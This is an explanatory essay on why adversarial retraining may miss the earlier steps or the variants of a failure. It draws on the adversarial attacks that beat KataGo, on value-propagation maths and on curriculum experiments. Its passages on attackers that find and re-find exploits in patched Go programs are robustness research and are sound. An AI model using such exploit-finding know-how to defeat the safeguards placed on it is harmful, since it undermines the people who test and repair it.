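# Adversarial retraining and the earlier causes of a failure

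## What a patch can miss: earlier steps and other versions of the same failure

Adversarial retraining is a way to repair an AI system after someone has found a reliable method of making it fail. The developers add examples of the failure to the training data and train the system further. This may share a weakness with ordinary machine repairs, which can fix the immediate fault but leave its cause in place. Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* retells an example from Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota engineer, about a machine that stopped when an overload blew its fuse. The overload came from a dry bearing, which was dry because the lubrication pump was weak. The pump was weak because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because nobody had fitted a strainer to keep metal scraps out. Replacing only the fuse would get the machine running again, but the new fuse would eventually blow too.

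One hypothesis is that retraining works like the new fuse. A system that trains on a failure might correct its behaviour only in situations close to the visible breakdown, and keep making the earlier choices that led there. A rival explanation fits much of the same evidence. The retrained system may handle the whole course of the failure it trained on but still fall for a slightly different version of it. Developers should train on earlier situations if the first explanation is right, and on a wider range of attacks if the second is.

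### Values, search and the rules of Go

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a board position. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick its next action, usually by giving each available action a probability. A *value estimate* is the system's prediction of how things will end from a given state. The true value of a state *s* under a policy π is the expected total reward from following π from *s* onward. If a win earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0, the true value is the probability of winning. This value depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same position can have a value of 0.9 for a player who will find the saving move and 0.1 for one who won't.

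KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learns by playing against itself, which is called *self-play*. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe its neural network as having two main outputs, a policy over next moves and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, averages the result into its scores for the moves that led there, and then repeats the process. The number of positions it examines is its number of *visits*, and more visits usually mean stronger play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits and tested KataGo at up to 65,536. They also suspect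 that self-play is a source of weakness, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that a different opponent would steer it into.

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all of them (*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, 2025). An *eye* is an empty space that a group encloses. The opponent can never capture a group with two separate eyes, because a stone played into either eye would have no liberties of its own and would still leave the group a liberty in the other.

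Suppose a surrounded group's only inner space is three empty points in a row. If its owner plays the middle point, the group has two eyes and lives. If the opponent plays there first, the group can no longer make two eyes. Go players then call it dead, although all its stones are still on the board and the capture may come many moves later.

### The chain that leads to a failure

An *exploit* is a repeatable way of making a trained system fail; here, say, a sequence of moves after which a program reliably leaves that middle point open. A *patch* is further training on examples of an exploit, meant to remove it. (Researchers in image recognition also use the word for printed stickers that fool classifiers, which are a separate subject.) The *failure chain* is the sequence of states from the first set-up of the exploit to the visible failure:

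s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₄ → s₅ → s₆

In s₁ the attacker starts to surround the group. In s₂ the ring is half closed, and the group could still connect to friendly stones outside. In s₃ the ring is closed, three points remain inside, and the program is to move. By s₄ the attacker has taken the middle point, by s₅ it has filled most of the remaining liberties, and in s₆ it captures the group. This capture is the *observable failure*, the event at which anyone can see that something went wrong. The *last avoidable state* is s₃, the latest state from which a correct choice still prevents the failure, because from s₄ onward the program can lose the group even if it plays perfectly.

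In reinforcement learning, states like s₄ and s₅ are called dead-ends. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome follows with probability 1 whatever the agent does next. To detect dead-ends, the paper sets the reward at −1 for reaching a bad final outcome and 0 for everything else. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Then −Q(s, a) is the lowest remaining probability of a bad outcome, and *s* is a dead-end exactly when Q(s, a) = −1 for every action. The last avoidable state is the last one on the chain where Q(s, a) is above −1 for some action. In the paper's study of sepsis patients in intensive care, the value estimates showed serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the interventions in the hospital record.

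People who debug teams of AI agents make a similar distinction. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) separate the "final failure symptom", where the bad outcome becomes observable, from the decisive error, a step whose correction would have turned the run into a success. When several steps qualify, they choose the earliest, following *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The earliest step is the natural choice for assigning blame, but the latest matters more for judging a patch because it shows how late a correction can still prevent the failure. Neither is easy to find from a log. In the 2025 paper, the best automated method identified the right step in only 8.77% of cases from hand-built agent systems.

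In a game, whether a position is lost also depends on the opponent. The programs that beat KataGo are generally poor at Go, and Wang and colleagues report that human amateurs beat them. A position that is hopeless against perfect play may therefore be survivable against these programs. Here, "avoidable" means avoidable whatever the attacker does.

### Why a late fix can be enough

Ohno's example suggests going back to the strainer. A chain of choices, though, offers more than one place to get off. Suppose the chain passes through *n* avoidable states, and let εᵢ be the probability that the system, having reached the *i*-th of them, fails to take the way out. Then

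P(failure) = ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

With three such states and a 90% chance of missing each, the system fails in about 73% of attempts. A patch that changes only the last factor, from 0.9 to 0.01, brings the total below 1%. The system still reaches the last state about four times out of five, but then almost always avoids the failure. The earlier states are no longer dangerous, although the system behaves in them as it did before. If the patch covers only states *after* the last one where failure is avoidable, the system learns only to recognise that it has already lost, so none of the factors changes and the failure rate stays at 73%.

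*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) proves that an agent never enters a dead-end if it starts in a safe state and has a mechanism that corrects its behaviour beforehand. The proof assumes that the mechanism can identify where dead-ends begin. A patched network has to learn that boundary from examples, so it has no such guarantee.

The argument can also fail if getting out takes several correct moves in a row, because a system that has learned only the first will still lose. Or the attacker can remove the way out. Suppose two groups each need their middle point at the same moment. One move saves only one of them, so the last position from which both could be saved comes earlier, before the attacker closed the second ring. A patch limited to the familiar late position would miss that earlier one.

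Training on lost positions can sometimes help a program avoid the earlier mistake. At s₃, a program with a tree search examines s₄ before it moves. If its network now scores s₄ as lost, the search can reject the moves that permit it, and the program plays the middle point. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, found the same effect in chess, where search corrected the network's bad move preferences when its value estimates were accurate. Depending on the training rule, a corrected estimate can also spread to earlier states during training.

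### Three possible results, and how to tell them apart

An *earlier-state gap* remains when the patched system handles the end of a failure chain but still errs earlier in the chain. By the argument above, this gap is harmless if the part the system handles includes the last state from which the failure can be avoided, and its way of avoiding the failure from there still works. A *variant gap* remains when the system handles the version of the exploit it was trained on but not a different version, at any stage of the chain. If neither gap remains, the patch has fixed the failure.

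Software patches have long missed variants of the flaws they were meant to fix. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero team, reviewed the 18 "zero-days" (flaws that attackers use before a fix exists) detected in real attacks and disclosed in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In a Windows case and a Chromium case, the vendor had blocked the route used in the demonstration attack but had not fixed the underlying flaw, so attackers returned by another route. One iOS fix checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum. In two of the nine, however, the earlier fix had worked until later changes undid it.

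Stone calls the unrepaired software fault a root cause, and Ohno would say the same of the missing strainer. But the missing strainer is an earlier step that led to the blown fuse, whereas the software fault is shared by several routes to failure. "Treating the symptom" can mean missing either kind of cause, so it is easy to mistake evidence of a variant gap for evidence that a patch failed to reach the earlier steps.

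What would separate them is the system's error at each distance from the failure, before and after the patch, on versions of the exploit that were in the training data and versions that were not. In the simplest cases the error would change like this:

| Result of the patch | Trained version, near the failure | Trained version, further back | Untrained version, near the failure | Untrained version, further back |
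|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier-state gap only | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Variant gap only | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Both gaps | falls | stays high | stays high | stays high |
| Real fix | falls | falls | falls | falls |

A win rate over whole games cannot show which of the four rows applies. Tseng and colleagues used fresh attackers, which are adversaries newly trained or trained further against the patched system, and these beat every defended version of KataGo they tried. That result rules out the bottom row, but it is not enough on its own to tell which of the other three applies.

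Haque and colleagues count a move as an error only if it changes the result under perfect play. Against a perfect attacker, a system makes one such error per chain, at the last state where it could still have avoided the failure, and every earlier move counts as correct. A tester therefore has to pool many chains, and should also record the system's value estimates, which can be badly wrong long before any move counts as an error.

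*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maps, on a small scale, where a trained attacker succeeds against a decoder before and after adversarial training. The decoder is a neural network that uses check measurements to work out which errors have struck a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. After the attacker trained again, successes at the old weak point fell from 36,610 before the patch to 1,339, and most successes were now at a different node in the same time step, as in a variant gap. But these time steps are parts of the decoder's input, not stages in a chain of decisions, so the result is better as a model for the method than as evidence about the hypothesis.

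The chess work is the best model for measuring error by distance from the end of the game. Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program built on much the same design as KataGo, on endgames with three or four pieces, for which databases list the correct result of every position. With king and queen against king and rook, the network alone made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions. A search of 400 simulations, roughly 400 visits, reduced them to 46, all at the greater distances from the end. Nobody had patched this program, so search alone can produce what looks like an earlier-state gap, with errors only further from the end. A fair comparison therefore has to hold visits fixed and preferably include a run with no search. The network alone also erred more at distances with fewer positions, so a high error rate at some distances may only reflect scarce examples.

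Go has no such database for the full board. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used an exact solver, which works only on small boards and on endgames with a special structure. On 22 textbook problems, KataGo's strong network, with 100 visits, found a correct move 73.6% of the time. Longer searches helped at first and then made the results worse, and on one problem with a single winning move, KataGo still missed it after more than 200,000 visits. So a tester cannot rely on longer KataGo searches to judge a patched version's moves. People may be able to judge play against the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring-shaped group. Tseng and colleagues note that humans understand the attack well enough to teach a novice how to stop it.

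## How a corrected value spreads backwards from a failure

A patch that covers only the end of a failure chain can still improve the system's estimates for earlier states, because some training rules pass a correction back from each state to the one before it. How far back the correction goes depends mostly on the training rule and on where the training episodes begin. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a final result, such as one game. A small example shows how large both effects can be.

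### A chain on which every estimate is wrong

In one example of a failure chain, the system always makes the same moves and always loses. A loss counts as 0, so the true value of every state is 0, but the system starts with an estimate of 1 for each state. Each state has a number d, its distance from the end, so d = 0 is the last state before the result and d = 5 comes five steps earlier. In each episode the system runs through the whole chain, loses, and adjusts its estimates.

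A *one-step backup* moves the estimate for a state towards the estimate for the next state. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, and they call the practice of correcting one estimate from another *bootstrapping*. Let V(d) be the estimate and let *a* be the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that each update closes. The rule is

V(d) ← V(d) + a × [V(d − 1) − V(d)]

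At the last state, the update uses the actual result, 0, in place of V(d − 1). The updates follow the order of play, so each one uses the next state's value from before the episode.

After the first episode only the last state has changed, from 1 to 1 − a. Everywhere else the rule compared a 1 with another 1 and found nothing to correct. The second episode also changes the state at d = 1, but only by a², which is 0.01 if a = 0.1. In general, the error Eₖ(d) after k episodes is

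Eₖ(d) = (1 − a) × Eₖ₋₁(d) + a × Eₖ₋₁(d − 1)

The same equation describes a counter on a board. The counter starts on state d. Once per episode someone tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability *a*, and each head moves the counter one state towards the end. Eₖ(d) is the probability that the counter is still on the chain after k tosses. Since it leaves the chain on head number d + 1,

Eₖ(d) = P(Binomial(k, a) ≤ d)

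where Binomial(k, a) is the number of heads in k tosses.

With a = 0.1 and k = 50, the coin comes up heads five times on average. The error at the last state is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Five steps earlier it is still 0.62, and ten steps earlier it is 0.99, so after fifty defeats the system still rates that state as almost certainly won. The correction moves back by roughly one state every ten episodes, and the error at d = 10 eventually falls to 0.005, after about 208 episodes.

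An *outcome target* skips the intermediate estimates and moves every visited state directly towards the final result, a method also known as Monte Carlo learning:

V(d) ← V(d) + a × [0 − V(d)]

The error after k episodes is now (1 − a)ᵏ at every state in the chain. With the same numbers as before, this is 0.005 whether the state is next to the failure or a hundred steps away.

Outcome targets do much better here, but the comparison favours them because nothing on this chain is random. In most tasks, the final result depends on chance at every later step, whereas a one-step target depends on chance at only one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that outcome targets are right on average but noisy, while one-step targets have little noise but include any error in the next state's estimate. Richard Sutton, who proposed TD learning in 1988, showed that it could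 learn faster than the Monte Carlo method on a small random walk. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model that predicts whether a robot will complete its task. Both methods estimate the same average value there, but one-step backups tracked progress in simulated tasks better.

### Faster ways back along the chain

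Some of the delay comes from the order of the updates, since each state learns from an estimate that is one episode out of date. *ReversedQ* (2026) avoids this by waiting until the episode ends, then updating from the last state to the first. On the chain above, the error becomes P(Binomial(k + d, a) ≤ d), which is 0.52 at d = 5 and 0.97 at d = 10. The improvement is small because each update still closes only a tenth of the gap.

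*Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) combines the reverse order with a learning rate of 1, which carries the result all the way back in a single pass. This works well when there is one episode to learn from. But Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) point out in *RUDDER* that in a plain table of values, a learning rate of 1 erases everything learned from earlier episodes, so it cannot average over results that vary.

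Another option is to correct each state from the estimate several steps ahead. With a target five steps ahead, the correction needs a fifth as many jumps to travel the same distance, and the error at d = 10 falls from 0.99 to 0.11. The analysis in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) similarly finds that targets spanning h steps can reduce the build-up of bootstrapping errors by a factor of up to h.

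*Eligibility traces* are intermediate between one-step backups and outcome targets. The system keeps a record of the states it has recently visited. When an estimate is wrong, it corrects the values of all those states at once, multiplying the correction by λ for each step back. (If the task also discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the multiplier is γλ.) Setting λ to 0 gives one-step backups, and 1 gives outcome targets. With λ = 0.9, the first defeat on the chain gives the state at d = 5 about 59% of the correction that the last state receives, and the state at d = 10 about 35%.

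The counter helps here too. With traces, each head moves the counter a random number of states, 1/(1 − λ) on average. If the updates take effect at the end of each episode, the error is

Eₖ(d) = P(Binomial(k, a) ≤ Binomial(d, 1 − λ))

where the two binomial variables are independent. With λ = 0.9 this gives an error of about 0.02 at d = 5 and 0.06 at d = 10, but 0.57 at d = 50. Traces therefore make the correction travel about ten times as far, and distance still matters on a long chain.

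The errors that remain after 50 episodes with a learning rate of 0.1 are:

| Training rule | d = 0 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step backups, in order of play | 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| One-step backups, last state first | 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Targets five steps ahead | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Eligibility traces, λ = 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Outcome targets | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

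### Is the delay exponential?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with one-step backups, the number of updates needed to correct an estimate grows exponentially with the delay before the reward. If that were true, a patch would have almost no chance of reaching the early part of a long failure chain.

The paper's theorem concerns the first correction. If all estimates start at 0 and the only reward comes at the end, the first update to reach a state i steps before the last one has size αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward, where α is the learning rate. The paper also proves that eligibility traces decay as (γλ)ᵏ over k steps. Both results are correct, and in the chain above the first correction to reach d = 10 is likewise tiny, at 0.1¹¹, or one hundred-billionth. But later corrections are much larger, and about 208 episodes are enough to fix that estimate, so a tiny first correction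 does not prove that the whole repair takes exponentially long. The paper excludes agents that always follow the same path and limits its claim to random paths, but the theorem does not establish exponential growth in the total number of updates for those either.

In the paper's experiments, longer delays slowed learning seriously, but less than exponentially. In a task called The Choice, only the agent's first action affects the expected reward, random events then add noise, and the reward arrives at the end. Averaged over 100 trials, Q-learning, a one-step method that estimates the value of each action, needed 66,141 episodes at a delay of 10 steps, 171,572 at 20 and 466,531 at 40, even with eligibility traces. (The table's caption names a different task, but the text around it ties these numbers to The Choice.) Each doubling of the delay multiplied the number of episodes by about 2.6 or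 2.7. Under exponential growth, that factor would have risen sharply from one doubling to the next.

Monte Carlo learning was faster but also slowed, needing 10,921 episodes at a delay of 10 and 56,945 at 40, because of the noise that the worked example leaves out. RUDDER hardly slowed, needing 3,520 episodes at a delay of 10 and 3,850 at 35. It trains a separate network to predict the final reward from the states and actions so far, then credits each step with the change in that prediction. Applied to a failure chain, this would put the penalty at the move that lost the group instead of at the capture, but only if the network's prediction drops at that move. The method can also create spurious rewards, according to the RUDDER paper.

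### When every episode starts near the end

Now suppose developers patch the system with episodes that all begin at d = 5, five steps before the last state. One-step backups correct the estimates for the six states from d = 5 to d = 0, but slowly for those near d = 5. Outcome targets correct all six at the same rate. But no episode includes d = 6 or any earlier state, so neither rule updates those estimates, and they stay at 1 however many episodes are run.

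Outcome targets even make the boundary sharper, with an error of 0.005 at d = 5 and 1 at d = 6 after 50 episodes. This is the simplest form of the earlier-state gap, and it comes from the choice of starting states, not from a slow training rule. The gap may do no harm if the last state from which the failure can be avoided falls inside the trained stretch, but the estimates before that stretch are still wrong. Several research groups have varied where training episodes start, and the next section covers their experiments.

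The system can do better on the earlier states in two ways. The network may generalize to them from the later ones, or the program may search ahead until it reaches positions that the patch has corrected.

Just outside the trained stretch, looking one move ahead is enough. From d = 20 the program has to follow the attacker's plan for fifteen moves, and the way KataGo searches makes that harder. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the formula by which the program chooses which move *c* to explore next:

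V(c) + C × P(c) × √(total visits to all the moves) / (1 + visits to c)

V(c) is the average of the network's value estimates over all positions examined after that move, P(c) is the probability the network's policy gives the move, and C is a constant that sets how widely the program explores.

Suppose the search examines 100 positions after a losing move, and only 10 of them lie in the part of the chain that the patch corrected. If the network gives those 10 a value of 0 and the other 90 a value of 1, the average is 0.9, and the move still looks good. The average should fall as the search continues, because the search favours the attacker's best moves on the attacker's turns. But if the policy gives the attacker's next move a very low probability, the search may rarely visit it and never look far enough ahead. More visits let a program detect the danger more moves in advance, but they don't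 correct the network's estimates.

### Programs that learn from the final result

Much of the evidence about patches comes from KataGo, and KataGo does not learn its values by one-step backups. Its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training. At the end of each game the program records the result *z* as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. For every position in the game, training then reduces

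(z − v)² − π · log p

where *v* is the network's value estimate, π is the distribution of moves that the search preferred and **p** is the network's own distribution. (The full formula has a further term that keeps the network's weights small.) The value estimate thus has an outcome target. As Wu describes it, KataGo also trains its value estimate on the result of the game, with a slightly different measure of error.

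The slow backward spread in the first row of the table matters little for these programs, because a lost game corrects the value of the opening position as directly as that of the position before the capture. Which positions appear in the training games matters much more. In ordinary AlphaZero training, every game starts from the initial position of the board (*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, 2023).

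Some versions of the design still use estimates as targets. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that stops games at a move limit. A stopped game has no result, so the program runs a full search on the final position and uses that value as the target. At the later of two checkpoints, this value predicted the eventual result better than a piece count did, with a squared-error score of 0.193 against 0.388 (lower is better). But if a game stops before an exploit has played out, and the search does not detect the coming failure, the target will be wrong.

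Outcome targets also have two weaknesses that matter for a patch. The first is that they carry little information. A game of 200 moves yields 200 search results for training the policy, but only one win or loss for training the value estimate. Wu gives the example of a program that loses because it wrongly judged some stones to be safe. The result alone does not identify those stones, so the network may need many such games to learn which ones it misjudged. KataGo therefore also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end. If the opponent captures a group that the network had rated as safe, the error appears at exactly those points.

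The other weakness is that early positions in a failure chain can also occur in harmless games. Suppose 100 training games pass through the same early position, and the program loses the 5 against the attacker and wins the other 95. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the average target for the position is 0.95. This is a fair estimate for the mixture of opponents in training, but the true value against the attacker is 0. Nearly every game that reaches the position just before the capture is a loss, so the target there is close to 0. The network's estimate can therefore be right near the failure and far too optimistic earlier on, even after training on whole games with outcome targets. Repeating the same mixture of games would not change this, but a larger share of games against the attacker would, and a search that finds the attacker's best replies might. The effect should be weak if the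 attacker's games diverge from ordinary ones early.

Outcome targets are not always the more accurate choice in games. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, compared an AlphaZero program with one that used only one-step backups. They chose games for which a solver can give the true value of every test position, including Connect Four and the connection game Hex on a 7×7 board. For a position *s*, the one-step program's target was

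y(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) − γV(f(s, a))]

Here *a* is a legal move (not the learning rate), R is the reward for playing it, and f(s, a) is the resulting position. The minus sign is needed because V is always the value for the player about to move, and after the move that is the opponent. Unlike the backups on the chain above, this rule compares every legal move, not only the one the program played.

One-step backups produced more accurate values in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 search simulations per move. The program looked just one move ahead when it played against the 512-simulation AlphaZero, and it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex on a scale from −1 to 1. Putting its values into the search of another AlphaZero-style program also made that program stronger at Othello and 9×9 Go.

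This is consistent with the calculation on the chain, which is about speed. Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves and 7×7 Hex at most 49, and Boige and colleagues trained both programs for 2.4 million updates, so the corrections had plenty of time to reach the opening. The one-step rule then has an advantage, because its target for a position does not depend on every later mistake in that game. A patch is usually much shorter than a full training run, so it may stop before the corrections reach the opening. Boige and colleagues also call the choice of training positions central to their method, since it improves values only on the kinds of positions it samples. They did not test full-size Go or chess.

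### What a network changes

The calculations so far treat each state's value as a separate entry in a table. A neural network computes every value from the same weights, so correcting one state's value also shifts the estimates for others. The shift depends on how similarly the network represents the states, which need not match how close they are in the chain. This effect, which a table cannot show, could help or undermine a patch.

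Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it with a quantity they call *interference*. For two states x and y it is

ρ = ∇J(x) · ∇J(y)

where J is the training error at a state and ∇J is its gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest as the weights change. If ρ is positive, a training step on x also reduces the error at y. If it is 0, the two states are independent, as in a table. A negative ρ means that improving x makes y worse.

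The experiments used networks trained on three Atari video games (Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest) and measured how an update on one state changed the error at states up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network learned from fixed targets, such as the actual final returns, the error tended to fall at neighbouring states too, especially within about 10 steps. With Q-learning, the effect was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. In a separate test with eligibility traces, the gradients at neighbouring states became more alike as λ approached 1.

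Bengio and colleagues think bootstrapping is responsible, because it can give neighbouring states conflicting corrections. They compare two rows of value estimates in a task without rewards: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. In both rows, each estimate differs from the next by 1. In the first row, every estimate should rise towards its successor, so a network that raises several neighbours together improves them all. In the second row, every other estimate should fall, so raising neighbours together makes half of them worse.

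*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that networks trained by temporal-difference (TD) learning come to update their estimates much as a lookup table would, so an update on one state has little effect on others. The effect on other states was larger in networks that learned a policy directly. A network could not extrapolate to new states if updates on one state had no effect on others (*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, 2022).

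If an AlphaZero-style program overrates every position in a failure chain, outcome targets push all of those estimates in the same direction, so a correction has a better chance of spreading to nearby positions that the patch left out. The correction may spread less in Go than in Atari games, because two Atari screens ten steps apart are often nearly identical, while ten moves in Go add up to ten stones to the board.

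Generalization can also spread errors. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) studied an agent that wandered at random through small two-dimensional maps with walls and reward zones. Two points on either side of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but one may be close to a reward and the other far from it or cut off. The network smoothed over the jump in value at the wall. The resulting error stayed close to the wall with outcome targets, but with one-step backups it spread deep into the surrounding area, because each wrong estimate became a target for the states next to it. The paper calls this spread *leakage propagation*.

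They also prove that it must happen on a simple chain. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on. From each state after 0 the agent moves one step further away with probability p, which is below one half, and one step back with probability q = 1 − p. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, but the network is unable to get state 0 right and gives it the value α. One-step backups then settle at

V(s) = α × rˢ, where r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

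With p = 0.4 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the network's error ten steps from the mistake is about 5% of the error at the mistake. With γ = 0.99 it is about 64%, and as γ approaches 1 the error hardly fades with distance. With outcome targets, only state 0 would be wrong.

More training does not remove this error, because the one-step rule converges to it. Go has something like the wall too. When the attacker takes the middle point of a group's last three empty points, the board changes by a single stone, but the group goes from alive to dead. If the network fails to distinguish the two positions, a program trained with one-step backups would carry the mistake into earlier positions. Outcome targets should keep the mistake more local. Penedones and colleagues greatly reduced the leakage with a hand-made representation that put the two sides of each wall far apart, so the problem comes partly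 from which states the network treats as similar.

The closest match to the worked example in a neural network is an experiment in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025). It used a "combination lock", a long row of states, each with one correct action out of two. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The training data covered all the states evenly, so missing states could not explain any errors. The experiment compared a network trained with one-step targets to one trained with targets 64 steps ahead, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states.

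The one-step network did worse as the locks got longer, and its errors grew with distance from the end. The two networks had similar errors against their own training targets, but the one-step network was far less accurate against the true values. Each of its estimates roughly agreed with the next one, but small errors added up along the row. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. A developer who used one-step backups for a patch could therefore see a low training error while the early part of the chain was still wrong.

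One-step backups had opposite results in the lock and the board games, most likely because of length, since the shortest lock was more than five times as long as a game of Hex. Structure may matter too. The lock's states are in random order, so the network cannot use what it learns about one state to judge the next, whereas neighbouring board positions share most of their pieces. But Boige and colleagues also found more accurate values with one-step backups in artificial games without a board, which suggests that structure is not the whole explanation.

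All of these networks learned from scratch, whereas a patch starts from a network that has already learned to treat certain positions as alike. If it treats an early position in a failure chain like the late positions in the patch, correcting the late positions may also correct the early one. If it treats the early position like the many positions with safe groups from ordinary games, the patch may leave the early estimate unchanged, or lower it along with the estimates for the safe groups.

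## Experiments that change where training episodes begin

In 2019 KataGo's developers tried to teach it one very hard Go problem, mainly by choosing where its training games began. Some early choices in the problem have effects up to 100 moves later, so the developers were trying to correct mistakes made long before their consequences appear.

### A week on one Go problem

The problem is number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, and many players consider it the hardest ever composed. Black moves first in a position that covers much of the board, and the solver has to find the score under perfect play. Jane Street, the trading firm behind the project, reports on its blog that all earlier programs missed many of the key moves.

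Training began with KataGo's strongest network at the time and ran for a week on 28 graphics processors. About 30% of the self-play games were ordinary ones, to preserve the program's general strength. Roughly 12% started at the first position of the problem, and roughly 58% started at later positions along known lines, taken from human solutions and from KataGo's own preferred moves in the first few days.

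A random choice among the known positions would have favoured late ones, because the lines keep branching. If every position had two recorded continuations, there would be about a thousand times as many positions ten moves later. The developers therefore made later positions less likely to be chosen, so that each move number came up about equally often. They used the human lines only as starting positions and never told the network which moves were right. They also gave one side enough extra points to make each start roughly even by KataGo's estimate, so that winning required precise play.

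By the end of the week, KataGo confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found, and its play accounted for single-liberty differences in the major fights. It also suggested three new moves in the main line, which changed the likely result from a 3-point win for Black to a 2-point win for White. But it found the "guzumi", a strange move that human analysts had placed in the main line, only in the last few days. In a few lines its value estimates were still far from the results when the moves were played out, and in some it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

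The late discovery may reflect a kind of delay that the worked example of a chain left out. Even with outcome targets, the result after a good early move depends on how well the program plays the rest of the game. Until it can handle the later fights, the right early move may lose as often as a wrong one. A simpler explanation is that the network's policy may have given such an odd move so little probability that the search rarely tried it. The blog post has no measurements that would distinguish between these explanations.

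The developers, who describe the project as informal, did not run a control in which every game on the problem began at its first position. The benefit of the later starts is therefore unknown, since a week of games from the first position might have taught the network much the same.

Human analysts then searched, as an attacker would, for lines that the network still misplayed. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021), the 2019 network delayed the guzumi too long and failed to avoid a triple ko, a repeating fight that ends the game without a result. A network with further training, from December 2020, played the guzumi early, but it was still vulnerable to the triple ko if Black delayed the guzumi anyway. This is the reverse of an earlier-state gap, because training had corrected the early choice but not the play that followed a wrong one. The network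 handled the later fight better only after extended training on it.

The analysts also found something closer to a variant gap when one of them tried a known sequence in a different order, which the network had apparently not been trained on much. About half of a series of self-play games from that position contained mistakes, and more visits did not always reduce them. After the trainers added these games to the training data, the network played the position far better, though still not perfectly.

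### The Flying Dagger opening

KataGo's developers also used starting positions to repair a weakness in the Flying Dagger, a very complicated opening sequence in one corner of the board. *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks trained with 5–10% human and other outside data. The developers started self-play games from positions in this data or used the positions as "hints", which made the search look more deeply at a particular unexpected move. They hoped the new networks would handle the opening much better, though still imperfectly, but warned that the networks might be slightly weaker in games against other KataGo networks.

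A program trained without these positions offers a rough comparison. *Vision transformer*, a page on the website for the attacks by Wang, Tseng and their colleagues, describes a Go program that they trained like AlphaZero but with a different type of network. At 65,536 visits per move, it lost to the professional player Ryan Li, who began the Flying Dagger at move 8. The program made clear mistakes at moves 34, 36 and 38, was well behind by move 61 and resigned after 209 moves. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, which the program won.

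The loss suggests that ordinary self-play tends not to teach programs this opening well, and that seeding early positions helped KataGo. But this was a single game, and the two programs also differ in their networks and overall strength. KataGo's developers later also used seeding against the cyclic attack, in about 0.1% of self-play games according to *Early adversarial training*.

### Moving the start back from the goal

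Most other experiments with starting states taught a system a new skill, and no attacker then searched for what it had missed. Early states matter more for a skill than for an exploit. If a task takes n correct steps in a row, and the system gets each one right with probability p, then

P(success) = pⁿ

One weak step anywhere can make the attempt fail, while repairing one late state can be enough to stop an exploit. These experiments can therefore show how far back learning reaches, but not whether an attacker could exploit the earlier states it does not reach.

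*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots that earned a reward only for reaching a goal. The first episodes began next to the goal. Random walks of 50 steps produced new starting states, and the method kept those from which the robot succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. The next random walks began from those states, so the starts gradually moved away from the goal. The method also reused some older starts so that the robot would not forget how to succeed from them. In the control runs, each episode began at a random point in the full range of positions.

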